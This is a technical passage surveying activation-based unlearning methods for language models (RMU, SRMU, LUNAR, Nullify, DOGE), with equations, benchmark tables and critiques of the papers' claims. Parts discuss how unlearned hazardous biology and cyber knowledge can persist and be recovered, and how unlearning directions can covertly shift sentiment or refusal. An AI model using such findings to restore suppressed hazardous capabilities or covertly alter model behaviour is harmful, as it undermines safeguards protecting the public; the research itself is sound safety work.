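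The right value of $c$ depends on the layer, since activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, whose target is $\beta\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert u$, so the target's length is always the same multiple of the original activation's length.

Li and colleagues compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. This saves memory because the later layers don't have to run during training. Their retain set is general Wikipedia text. They also collected retain texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text, because training on similar text made the model relearn what it was meant to forget.

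### RMU's results in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models that were strong for their size at the time. They evaluated the models on WMDP, MMLU, and MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
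| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The three older methods that Li and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B did far worse. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, left biology accuracy at 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00. SCRUB lowered biology accuracy the most of the three, but only to 43.8%, with MMLU at 51.2%. Like CUT, the paper's earlier method, RMU sharply reduced accuracy on virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because the method cannot learn to distinguish introductory from hazardous virology using general Wikipedia text.

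### Does the direction need a meaning?

CUT's direction is the difference between a "novice" and an "expert" prompt, and was meant to represent ignorance of the subject. In their conference abstract, Li and colleagues instead name RMU, whose vector does not represent any concept, but their project web page still attributes the results to CUT.

Changing the vector made little difference to the scores. On Zephyr-7B, RMU's WMDP scores are two or three points higher than CUT's, and MMLU is almost the same. The comparison isn't controlled, because the question set shrank between the two versions and RMU also dropped $h_{\text{frozen}}$ from the target.

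Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Beyond forgetting*. They train forget activations towards $h_{\text{frozen}} + c\lambda$ and change only the unit vector $\lambda$ between runs. It is random in one run and a "truth" direction in another. They get the truth direction by training a linear classifier to separate true from untrue answers to half the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

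| Model and direction | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, truth | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B, truth | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

Using a meaningful direction instead of a random one slightly weakens forgetting on WMDP for Zephyr-7B and makes almost no difference for Mistral-7B. However, the truth direction raises TruthfulQA accuracy by about six points on both models, while the random direction hardly changes it.

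The same thing happens with sentiment, where the effect is harmful. Dang and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B along a direction running from negative to positive sentiment, then tested it on negative sentences from film reviews. The original model labelled 82.5% of them correctly. After unlearning, it labelled only 43.9% correctly and called 44.9% positive. Unlearning with a random direction left accuracy at 77.1%. They report similar effects for refusal, stereotypical bias, language and instruction-following, and see this both as a risk and as something developers might exploit.

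These side effects are also evidence that training spilled over beyond the forget set. That set contained biology and cybersecurity text, but no film reviews or questions about common misconceptions, so the model's answers on these would have stayed the same if training had moved only the forget activations. The likely cause is the same as for CUT, whose updates push every input that resembles forget text along the chosen direction. A random direction probably spills over just as much, but the effect is harder to see because later layers make little use of that direction. The MMLU scores support this, since they fall by similar amounts with both kinds of direction.

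Dang and colleagues also tried removing a direction from the forget activations instead of adding one, and found that the direction's meaning then matters a great deal. Removing the truth direction lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 32.9% on WMDP, but also lowered it by 6.4 points on MMLU and 12.9 points on TruthfulQA. Removing a random direction left WMDP accuracy at 50.2%. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to almost any given vector. By their bound, its cosine with a concept direction in 4,096 dimensions stays below 0.05 with a probability of at least 98.8%. Removing a random direction therefore changes the activation very little, whereas adding a large vector changes it regardless of its existing component in that direction.

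A random vector works only if it stays the same throughout training. If each step drew a new one, the updates would push the activations in unrelated directions and cancel out. The squared loss is lowest at the average target, and vectors drawn evenly from all directions average to zero, so the loss would be minimized by leaving the forget activations at $h_{\text{frozen}}$.

RMU's random vectors point in similar directions because all their entries are positive. Two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. The results of Li and colleagues therefore cover a fairly narrow cone of directions. Later experiments with random signs test directions outside this cone.

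### Choosing which features to move: SRMU

In SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to concentrate the push on the parts of the activation that matter most for the forget set. They average the activations over forget text to get $v_f$ and over retain text to get $v_r$, and compute an importance score for each entry $j$. In their best version, it is

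$$I_j = \log\!\left(1+\frac{(v_f)_j}{(v_r)_j+\epsilon}\right),$$

divided by the largest score so that no entry exceeds 1. (The formula only makes sense for non-negative averages, so the activations presumably enter as magnitudes.) The target for a forget token is then $c\,V\odot I$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and each entry of $V$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random.

$V$ is a vector of random signs, so it has no semantic content, although Chen and colleagues say it adds "controlled semantic deviation". All the information about the forget set is in the importance scores. As written, the loss also changes unimportant entries. Where $I_j$ is near zero, the target is near zero too, so training pulls that entry towards zero instead of towards its original value.

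The SRMU experiments used Zephyr-7B, with retain text either from Wikipedia or from the same field as the forget set. In the same-field text, about a fifth of individual words overlapped with the forget set in biology, and more than a quarter in cybersecurity. All runs took 150 steps with four examples per batch. For a fair comparison, the experiments included a search over the strength of the push for both RMU and Adaptive RMU. Each WMDP score below is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

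| Method | WMDP, Wikipedia as retain text | MMLU | WMDP, same-field retain text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as retain text, SRMU is slightly better than RMU on both measures, but the margins are small enough that another seed might reverse them. With retain text from the same field as the forget text, all three methods lose six or seven points on MMLU and still leave the model well above chance on WMDP. This is expected from the input side of the update, because when forget and retain tokens have similar activations, the two terms of the loss pull the same weights in opposite directions. SRMU reduces this conflict, but nearly all of its advantage over Adaptive RMU is in biology, where WMDP accuracy is 38.3%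 with SRMU and 49.3% with Adaptive RMU. On cybersecurity, the two methods are within a point of each other.

The ablations, all with Wikipedia as retain text, help to show which ingredient does the work:

| Target for the forget activations | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Positive random entries, as in RMU, with importance scores | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| Random signs without importance scores | 25.0 | 51.7 |
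| All signs $+1$, with importance scores | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| Zero vector | 53.9 | 58.4 |

Vectors with random signs and vectors with positive random entries point in very different directions but perform almost equally well, which supports the view that RMU's direction is arbitrary. Training forget activations towards zero had almost no effect, so the large added vector disables the model, and cancelling the old activation contributes little. This agrees with Li and colleagues' emphasis on the norm.

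The other two rows are harder to interpret. Importance scores never exceed 1, so leaving them out makes the target longer, and a longer target would also lower both WMDP and MMLU. The collapse with all signs at $+1$ can't come from direction alone, because the positive random vectors in the second row point within about 30 degrees of the all-$+1$ vector and don't cause a collapse. If Chen and colleagues used the same $c$, the random vectors are also about 1.7 times shorter, and this difference in length may be the cause.

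### LUNAR: redirecting towards a refusal

A model whose activations are trained toward a random point often produces nonsense on forget text. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains activations toward a point where the model already says it can't answer, so that it responds to forget text that way.

LUNAR needs a set of reference prompts that the model declines. If the model has had safety training, these can be harmful requests. Otherwise they can be questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. The unlearning vector is the mean activation on the reference prompts minus the mean on the forget prompts:

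$$r = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_F .$$

This is a difference-of-means direction, except that Shen and colleagues don't scale it to unit length. Adding the unscaled $r$ moves the mean forget activation exactly onto the mean reference activation, so the method needs no separate constant $c$. The loss penalises the distance between each forget activation and $h_{\text{frozen}} + r$, and between each retain activation and $h_{\text{frozen}}$.

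All the methods described so far fit the same template and differ mainly in the target they set for forget activations.

| Method | Target for a forget activation $h$ | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | $h + c\,v$ | Novice prompt minus expert prompt |
| RMU | $c\,u$ | Random |
| Adaptive RMU | $\beta\lVert h\rVert u$ | Random |
| SRMU | $c\,V\odot I$ | Random signs, weighted by importance |
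| Dang and colleagues, addition | $h + c\,\lambda$ | Random, or a classifier for a concept |
| LUNAR | $h + r$ | Declined prompts minus forget prompts |

To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues generate responses with the redirection applied at different layers. They score each response by its similarity to a sentence such as an apology for not having the information, minus its similarity to refusals on grounds of danger or ethics. They subtract the similarity to these refusals because using harmful requests as the reference set could teach the model to call a harmless question dangerous.

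The forget and reference prompts needn't be opposite in meaning. Shen and colleagues made three models forget well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, using each kind of reference prompt. In every case, the answers to the forget questions shared no words with the correct ones. Overlap on retained questions stayed at about 0.98 for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B and 0.86 for Gemma-7B, and barely differed between the two kinds of reference. For facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning, harmful requests worked better as reference prompts.

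### Why one matrix allows an exact solution

LUNAR trains only the down-projection matrix $W$ of one MLP, which is the MLP's last matrix and writes into the residual stream. The loss compares the outputs of this matrix with fixed targets. Everything before the matrix is frozen, so its inputs $a$ don't change during training. No nonlinear function follows it inside the MLP, so its output is $Wa$. If the loss sums squared distances, finding the best $W$ is therefore ordinary linear regression.

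Let $W_0$ be the original matrix and $W = W_0 + \Delta W$. The sum to minimise is

$$\sum_{i\in\text{forget}}\lVert \Delta W a_i - r\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\in\text{retain}}\lVert \Delta W a_i\rVert^2 .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\Delta W\,S = r\sum_{i\in\text{forget}}a_i^{\top}$ with $S = \sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}$ over all tokens, and therefore

$$\Delta W = r\,q^{\top}, \qquad q = S^{-1}\sum_{i\in\text{forget}} a_i .$$

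Shen and colleagues state the result for $W$ as a whole and add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $S$ so that the inverse exists. RMU has no such formula because it trains three successive layers with nonlinear functions between them, and changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

The form of $\Delta W$ reveals something that the loss hides. On the output side, the update lies entirely along $r$. On the input side, the factor $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which activations are large across both sets. With one forget token at $(3,1)$ and one retain token at $(3,0)$,

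$$S = \begin{pmatrix}18 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = S^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The exact solution removes the shared coordinate, although the loss does not explicitly require this. It shifts the forget token by $r$ and leaves the retain token unchanged, whereas a single gradient step from the original weights would shift the retain token nine-tenths as far as the forget token. Fully optimising a loss with a retain term can therefore produce the same separation that other methods impose by projection, provided that the retain set includes the shared features. If two tokens have identical activations, they cannot be separated, and the solution moves both halfway.

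In practice, Shen and colleagues use gradient descent, because the computation needed for the inverse grows with the cube of the input width. The formula still shows that training has a single well-defined end point, unlike gradient ascent. How close a run gets to that point depends on when it stops.

### What the Deviation Score rewards

Shen and colleagues measure success with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Deviation Score combines the overlap on forget questions with the shortfall on retain questions:

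$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-R_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

A lower score is better, and a score of zero means no overlap with the forgotten answers and perfect overlap with the retained ones. The main result comes from PISTOL, a benchmark of questions about fictitious contracts between companies.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
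| Direct preference optimisation | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 57.6 | 32.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift | 54.3 | 73.5 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |

In the conference version of *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) summarise this as an improvement of 2.9 to 11.7 times. The lower figure is relative to direct preference optimisation on Llama-2-7B, and the higher one to penalised gradient ascent on Gemma-7B. Against plain gradient ascent, LUNAR's gain is 5.5 to 9.1 times. On TOFU, that gain shrinks to 1.9 to 3.7 times, and LUNAR barely beats direct preference optimisation on Llama-2-7B, at 14.9 against 15.2. Shen and colleagues explain that LUNAR's refusals on TOFU repeat words from the question, which also occur in the dataset's longer answers.

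The retrained model in the last row of the table is the standard that unlearning is supposed to reach, yet its Deviation Score is four to six times worse than LUNAR's. When someone asks for the date of an unknown contract, the retrained model guesses, and some of its guesses share words with the correct answer, while a refusal shares none. A model can therefore score well by refusing, even if it still has the knowledge, and fluent nonsense on the forget set would score equally well. A developer may want refusals because they spare users from invented answers. But refusing is a different goal from behaving as if the model had never seen the data, and an outsider can sometimes infer from a refusal that information has been suppressed.

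*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods using forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. William Shen, LUNAR's first author, co-wrote the study, so the weak results for LUNAR don't come from researchers hostile to the method. On PISTOL, LUNAR's forget quality was 0.08 on two models and 0.28 on the third, while TULIP, the method the study proposes, reached 0.75 to 0.80. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, RMU averaged 0.14 and LUNAR 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.41 over three runs. Both did better than gradient difference, which scored 0.00.

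On WMDP biology, LUNAR lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B only from 64.7% to 55.3%. This is understandable if the test compares the model's scores for the letters A to D, as Li and colleagues' test does, because a tendency to refuse in free text needn't change which letter scores highest. RMU lowered accuracy only to 45.2%, with MMLU down to 51.2%, although Chen and colleagues had got the same model to 28.8% with RMU while keeping MMLU at 56.9%. RMU's results evidently depend a lot on tuning.

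Training one matrix takes relatively little time and memory. The conference version of the LUNAR paper claims a twentyfold gain in efficiency. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a complete run on Llama-2-7B, including evaluation, took 6.3 minutes with LUNAR and 14.5 with gradient ascent, a factor of 2.3. The memory saving was larger, with LUNAR using 16 GB and gradient ascent 79 GB.

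### Nullify: the same idea without new weights

Zhai and colleagues' method, Nullify, adds a correction to the activations while the model processes a prompt, without training the model. They build the direction $r$ from the forget questions. For each question, they record the activation after the question with its true answer and after the question with a fixed "I don't know". They then subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first to get $r$, which points from abstaining to answering.

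Let $h_\star$ be the activation at the last token of the prompt in some layer. Nullify changes the activation of every prompt token $t$ in that layer by

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\Delta P\,h_\star .$$

The projection $P$ keeps only the dimensions in which activations on retained prompts are smallest, three-quarters of the total in the main experiments. The matrix $\Delta$ comes from a regression that maps the projected forget activations onto $r$. A negative $\alpha$, usually $-2$, then pushes a forget prompt away from answering and towards abstaining. For a retained prompt, $Ph_\star$ is close to zero, and so is the correction. As in LUNAR's exact solution, a linear map sends forget activations along one vector and retained activations to nearly zero. Nullify enforces the second condition with a projection, whereas LUNAR only penalises violations. LUNAR trains a weight matrix, and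 Shen and colleagues merge the change into the model, although Zhai and colleagues' summary table lists LUNAR as leaving the base weights unchanged.

On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, Nullify reached a forget quality of 0.58 and kept the original model's utility of 0.62. In the same comparison, LUNAR reached a forget quality of 0.47 and a utility of 0.55, while gradient ascent had a forget quality below 0.01 and a utility of 0.00.

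In the ablations on the 5% split, removing the projection lowered utility to 0.36 even at the gentlest setting. Replacing $r$ with a random vector cut forget quality from 0.97 to 0.47 but hardly changed utility. The direction therefore matters here, unlike in RMU. The tests probably account for much of the difference. WMDP measures only whether the model picks the right letter, and any sufficiently large disturbance can stop it from doing so. Forget quality measures how closely the model's pattern of probabilities matches that of a retrained model, and a random push is less likely to produce a match.

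### Moved activations and stored knowledge

Nullify leaves all the original weights in place, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model completely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses access to answers only while it is switched on. Yet it passes the standard TOFU test for successful forgetting, forget quality, by a wide margin. Passing this test therefore can't establish that knowledge has left the weights. It also doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped giving the answers. On the plain forget questions, 25% of Nullify's outputs still contained the correct answer, compared with 8.5% for a retrained model.

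RMU and LUNAR change only a small share of a model's weights. RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers unchanged, and the matrix LUNAR changes holds less than 1% of Llama-2-7B's weights. If facts are spread over many layers, most of the weights that encode them survive, and the model has lost only its usual route from question to answer. Li and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

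Their main evidence against it came from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to pick the right WMDP answer from each layer's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. But RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on forget text, so a poor result shows only that the information isn't linearly readable from the activations when the model processes that question. The weights might still be able to produce it.

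*Forget What Comes Next* proves that a measure of the statistical dependence between forget activations and the next token is bounded by a multiple of RMU's forget loss. If the loss reaches zero, every forget activation equals $cu$, so the activations carry no information about the next token. This condition is stronger than necessary, since activations can differ from one another and still be uninformative about the next token. The guarantee covers only activations on text like the forget set, not the weights, and it no longer holds once further training or unfamiliar phrasing moves the activations away from $cu$.

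Real training runs don't reach zero loss. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with RMU to forget a fictitious author still gave the author's full name. The LUNAR model replied that the name was not provided, and a retrained model invented a different name.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests why intervening at a fixed layer can fail. They took a model retrained without the forget authors and had it predict the answers to forget questions token by token. It was right 61% of the time, since many tokens follow from grammar or from the question. When they replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the model trained on those authors, accuracy rose to 100%. That single vector already contained the answer, and the retrained model's later layers could decode it without any training on the authors. The layer from which this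 worked varied widely between tokens, so a method that intervenes at one layer for every fact acts too early for some and too late for others. When Kim and colleagues applied RMU's loss at a layer chosen separately for each input, its forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 in a single run, with almost no change in utility.

LUNAR seems to leave even more behind on data that a model has memorised. Zhai and colleagues tested this on the MUSE-News benchmark, using a privacy score that reflects how easily an observer can tell that the model trained on the forget texts. The ideal score is 0. The original model scored −98.7, LUNAR −99.8 and Nullify −5.2. LUNAR therefore barely changed detectable memorisation on this benchmark, despite a near-perfect Deviation Score on another. Nullify's good score is again not evidence of removal, because its weights are those of the original model.

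Researchers have recovered hazardous knowledge from models unlearned with methods like RMU. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* makes the same point. In their own tests, however, Shen and colleagues recovered little knowledge from models unlearned with LUNAR.

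## Amplifying one direction during training: DOGE

RMU and LUNAR use a direction to set a target for the model's activations. DOGE (Direction Guided Unlearning) instead aims to raise the loss on forget answers, as gradient ascent does, and uses a direction to alter the activations during training. Wen, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Lock on Target! Precision Unlearning via Directional Control* to keep the model from losing general ability or related knowledge, such as an author's books when only the author's address should be forgotten. They write in the abstract that DOGE "selectively applies updates along this direction", but their equations only amplify updates along the direction and still allow updates in all others.

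### Finding the direction

DOGE starts by choosing a few forget examples that look unlike the retain set. A sentence embedding turns each example into a vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors. Averaging these vectors over the whole retain set gives a centroid $c_R$, and DOGE keeps the $K$ forget examples with the largest distance

$$\lVert \mathrm{emb}(q) - c_R\rVert_2 .$$

Wen and colleagues use $K=12$. They select examples this way to get a clear contrast, because knowledge to be forgotten often resembles the knowledge closest to it.

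DOGE then runs the model on the 12 selected examples and the whole retain set. At each layer, it records the residual stream at the last token, because in these models only the last token's activations can depend on the entire input. Each layer's $u$ is the difference-of-means direction between the two sets of activations.

Selecting so few examples has drawbacks. The TOFU experiments use a forget set of 200 questions about 10 authors, and a mean over 12 random examples has about four times the sampling error of a mean over 200. The 12 selected examples are also the least typical of the forget set, so $u$ may describe what makes them unusual instead of what the 10 authors have in common. An example far from the retain set in the embedding also may not be far from it in the model's own activations.

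### Two altered forward passes

During training, DOGE edits the residual stream differently for forget and retain examples. On forget examples it adds the component along $u$ a second time, and on retain examples it removes that component:

$$\tilde h_F = (I + uu^{\top})h = h + (u\cdot h)\,u, \qquad \tilde h_R = (I - uu^{\top})h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u .$$

Let $\tilde L_F$ and $\tilde L_R$ be the losses of the edited model on forget and retain answers, and $L_R$ the ordinary retain loss. The total to minimise is

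$$L_{\text{DOGE}} = (1-p_r)\,L_R + p_r\,\tilde L_R - \tilde L_F .$$

The number $p_r$ is the probability that a retain example goes through the edit, and Wen and colleagues set it to 0.5. Without the edits, the formula is the gradient difference loss.

The paper's explanation of its final loss, $L_{\text{DOGE}}$, reverses the signs. Wen and colleagues write that training maximises the retain loss by gradient ascent and minimises the forget loss by gradient descent, but minimising $L_{\text{DOGE}}$ does the opposite. A model trained as the text describes would learn the forget answers better and lose the retained ones. The results show that the code follows the formula, because the probability of the forget answers falls. The balance between the two terms is also unclear, because an earlier formula weights the retain loss by $\lambda$, which the appendix sets to 0.5, but the final loss omits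 this weight.

The equations apply the edit at every layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. If each edit stays in the residual stream and neighbouring layers have similar directions, the component along $u$ doubles repeatedly. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and 32 by about four billion. Later layers would then receive almost nothing else, and the forget loss would be computed on a model that no longer works. The code presumably avoids this, perhaps by editing fewer layers, but the paper doesn't explain how. It also doesn't specify whether the edit applies to every token or only to the last one, where DOGE measured the direction.

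DOGE applies its edits only during training, so training raises the forget loss of the amplified model. The method works only if this forgetting carries over to the model without amplification, which is the one people use and benchmark.

### What the edits do to the gradient

Wen and colleagues don't derive the gradients. The following is an inference from their equations for an edit at a single layer.

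Take a matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream just before the edit and receives the input $a$. Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation $\tilde h$. On a forget example, the chain rule multiplies this gradient by $I + uu^{\top}$ on its way back to $W$, so the ascent step is

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\tilde g\,a^{\top} + \eta\,(u\cdot\tilde g)\,u\,a^{\top}.$$

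The first term is a complete gradient ascent step. The second adds the forget gradient's component along $u$ again, which doubles that component and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged.

For an edited retain example, the same argument gives a gradient of $\tilde g - (u\cdot\tilde g)\,u$, which has no component along $u$. But only some retain examples are edited. If $\tilde g$ were the same with and without the edit, the average retain gradient would keep a fraction $1-p_r$ of its component along $u$, or half at the default setting.

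| Part of the gradient | Gradient difference | DOGE with $p_r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient, along $u$ | 1 | 2 |
| Forget gradient, all other directions | 1 | 1 |
| Retain gradient, along $u$ | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Retain gradient, all other directions | 1 | 1 |

DOGE is therefore close to gradient difference, except that along $u$, forgetting becomes about four times stronger relative to retention. The balance stays the same in the other 4,095 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream.

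How much this changes an update depends on how much of the forget gradient already lies along $u$. If $u$ accounts for a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length, doubling the component raises the share to $4s/(1+3s)$. A share of 1% becomes 3.9%, and a share of 10% becomes 31%. Most of the update still goes in directions that DOGE does not control, unless $u$ already accounts for a large share of the gradient.

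Amplification changes the input to a matrix that reads the stream just after the edit. In the earlier worked example, the forget activation was $(3,1)$ and the retain activation $(3,0)$, so $u = (0,1)$ and amplification turns the forget activation into $(3,2)$. An update formed from $(3,2)$ acts on the ordinary forget input with strength 11 and on the retain input with strength 9. Rescaled to give 10 on the forget input, it acts on the retain input with strength 8.2. This is only slightly less than the 9 from plain gradient ascent, while an update confined to $u$ gives 0.

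Removing $u$ from retain examples may be more useful. The edited retain input to a reading matrix has no component along $u$, so the update satisfies $\Delta W u = 0$ and cannot change how the matrix responds to $u$. Retain training therefore cannot undo the forgetting along $u$, but it also cannot repair damage there, which matters for any retained text that uses $u$.

A method that does confine its updates provides a useful contrast. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, record the inputs that each trained matrix receives on retain text and find their main directions. With $P^{\perp}$ for the projection that removes those directions, they allow only updates of the form

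$$\Delta W = s\,BA\,P^{\perp},$$

where $B$ and $A$ are small trainable matrices and $s$ is a scaling constant. For an input made up entirely of the protected directions, $P^{\perp}h = 0$, so the matrix gives the same output as before regardless of what $B$ and $A$ learn. DOGE's forget step offers no such protection to any retained input, except by the accident of being orthogonal to the forget example.

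### Results on TOFU

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, then ran five epochs of unlearning on 5% of the dataset's authors. They report ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer, and the length-normalised probability of the correct answer. Both are percentages. Unlearning should lower them on the forget set and leave them high elsewhere.

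| Model | Forget ROUGE | Forget probability | Retain ROUGE | Retain probability | World facts ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 39.2 | 10.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 89.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.5 | 40.2 | 73.7 | 68.2 | 19.9 |
| Gradient difference | 56.3 | 50.9 | 72.3 | 67.9 | 20.3 |
| RMU | 44.9 | 43.8 | 77.8 | 91.0 | 21.7 |
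| Direct preference optimisation | 60.6 | 37.1 | 56.0 | 93.0 | 21.9 |
| NPO | 64.3 | 49.9 | 86.0 | 64.5 | 22.0 |
| DOGE | 50.5 | 30.4 | 52.9 | 69.2 | 19.8 |

DOGE lowers the probability of the forget answers by ten points more than gradient ascent does, and leaves the probability of the retained answers one point higher. But its ROUGE on retained questions is the lowest in the table, 21 points below gradient ascent's. Wen and colleagues claim that DOGE has the lowest forget ROUGE and forget probability of all the methods, but RMU's forget ROUGE is lower. RMU also does much better on both retain measures, so DOGE beats it only on forget probability.

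The drop in retain ROUGE is worse than it looks, because a model can score well above zero without knowing anything about an author. The retrained model gets 39.2 on the forget questions, probably because many answers repeat words from the question. DOGE's 52.9 on retained authors is only about 14 points above that, while gradient ascent's score is about 35 points above it. The DOGE model also answers questions about forgotten and retained authors almost equally badly, with a ROUGE difference of 2.4 points, compared with 15 for gradient ascent and 33 for RMU.

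Maini and colleagues explain how ROUGE and probability can disagree. ROUGE scores the text the model generates when it always picks the most likely next token, while probability scores the correct answer, with the model given the earlier correct tokens at each step. One wrong token near the start can make the rest of a generated answer wrong but barely affect the average probability. DOGE may cause such errors because it takes its direction from the last token of the input. If the input ends with the question, the model chooses the first word of its answer at that token. This explanation is a guess, since Wen and colleagues don't report where in an answer the errors occur.

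Every method badly damaged general knowledge. ROUGE on world facts, such as the capital of Australia, fell from 89.6 to between 19.8 and 22.0, with DOGE scoring lowest. On questions about real authors, it fell from 93.9 to 46.0 with DOGE and to 46.9 with gradient ascent. Wen and colleagues nevertheless say that DOGE forgets without compromising general performance. They cite its probability and truth ratio on world facts, which are the best of the six methods, but only by 0.3 and 0.1 points, and are both far below their values before unlearning. In Maini and colleagues' own runs with gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, ROUGE on world facts stayed relatively unchanged. The six methods use very different losses but scored within about two points of each other on world facts, so the drop probably comes from something in their shared set-up.

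### Separating the direction from the other changes

DOGE and gradient ascent differ in more than the update direction. DOGE also trains on retain examples, which gradient ascent doesn't use. The learning rates differ too. The paper's appendix lists $2\times10^{-6}$ for DOGE and gradient difference, and four times that, $8\times10^{-6}$, for gradient ascent, NPO, direct preference optimisation and RMU. (The main text gives a default of $2\times10^{-5}$ for TOFU, ten times DOGE's rate in the appendix.) A larger learning rate usually causes more forgetting and more damage, so a difference in scores needn't come from the direction.

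Gradient difference is a better baseline because it has the same learning rate and a retain loss. Wen and colleagues also run two ablations that each remove the direction from one side of the loss. Together, these runs show the effect of each edit with and without the other.

| Edits during training | Forget ROUGE | Forget probability | Retain ROUGE | Retain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient difference) | 56.3 | 50.9 | 72.3 | 67.9 |
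| Amplify $u$ on forget examples only | 60.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| Remove $u$ from retain examples only | 55.2 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 55.4 |
| Both (DOGE) | 50.5 | 30.4 | 52.9 | 69.2 |

Amplification alone had almost no effect on the forget or retain probability. Removing $u$ from retain examples without amplification lowered them by about 10 and 13 points, respectively, which looks like general damage. Combining the two lowered the forget probability by 20 points without lowering the retain probability, which is the best evidence in the paper that the direction contributes something. But every version that uses the direction has a retain ROUGE at least 19 points below that of gradient difference.

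Guiding the retain loss seems to help mainly with forgetting. In the ablations, removing that guidance raises forget probability from 30.4 to 51.5 but lowers retain probability only from 69.2 to 68.3. This fits the gradient analysis, since the guidance prevents retain training from restoring the model's response to $u$. Wen and colleagues instead conclude from the drop in retain probability that the guidance protects retained knowledge.

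In another ablation, Wen and colleagues computed $u$ without selecting the 12 most distant examples. Forget probability rose from 30.4 to 45.0 and forget ROUGE from 50.5 to 58.0. They suggest that the direction becomes too weak without selection. Because DOGE always scales $u$ to unit length, selection must change where it points, not its length. Retain probability rose to 75.5, but retain ROUGE fell to 45.3.

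The experiments lack a control that replaces $u$ with a random unit vector. Most activations would have a component close to zero along a random vector, so both edits would do very little, and the result should be close to that of gradient difference. If it weren't, the difference would have to come from something other than the direction. A random direction drawn from the main components of the activations would be a harder test, because its edits would be about as large as DOGE's.

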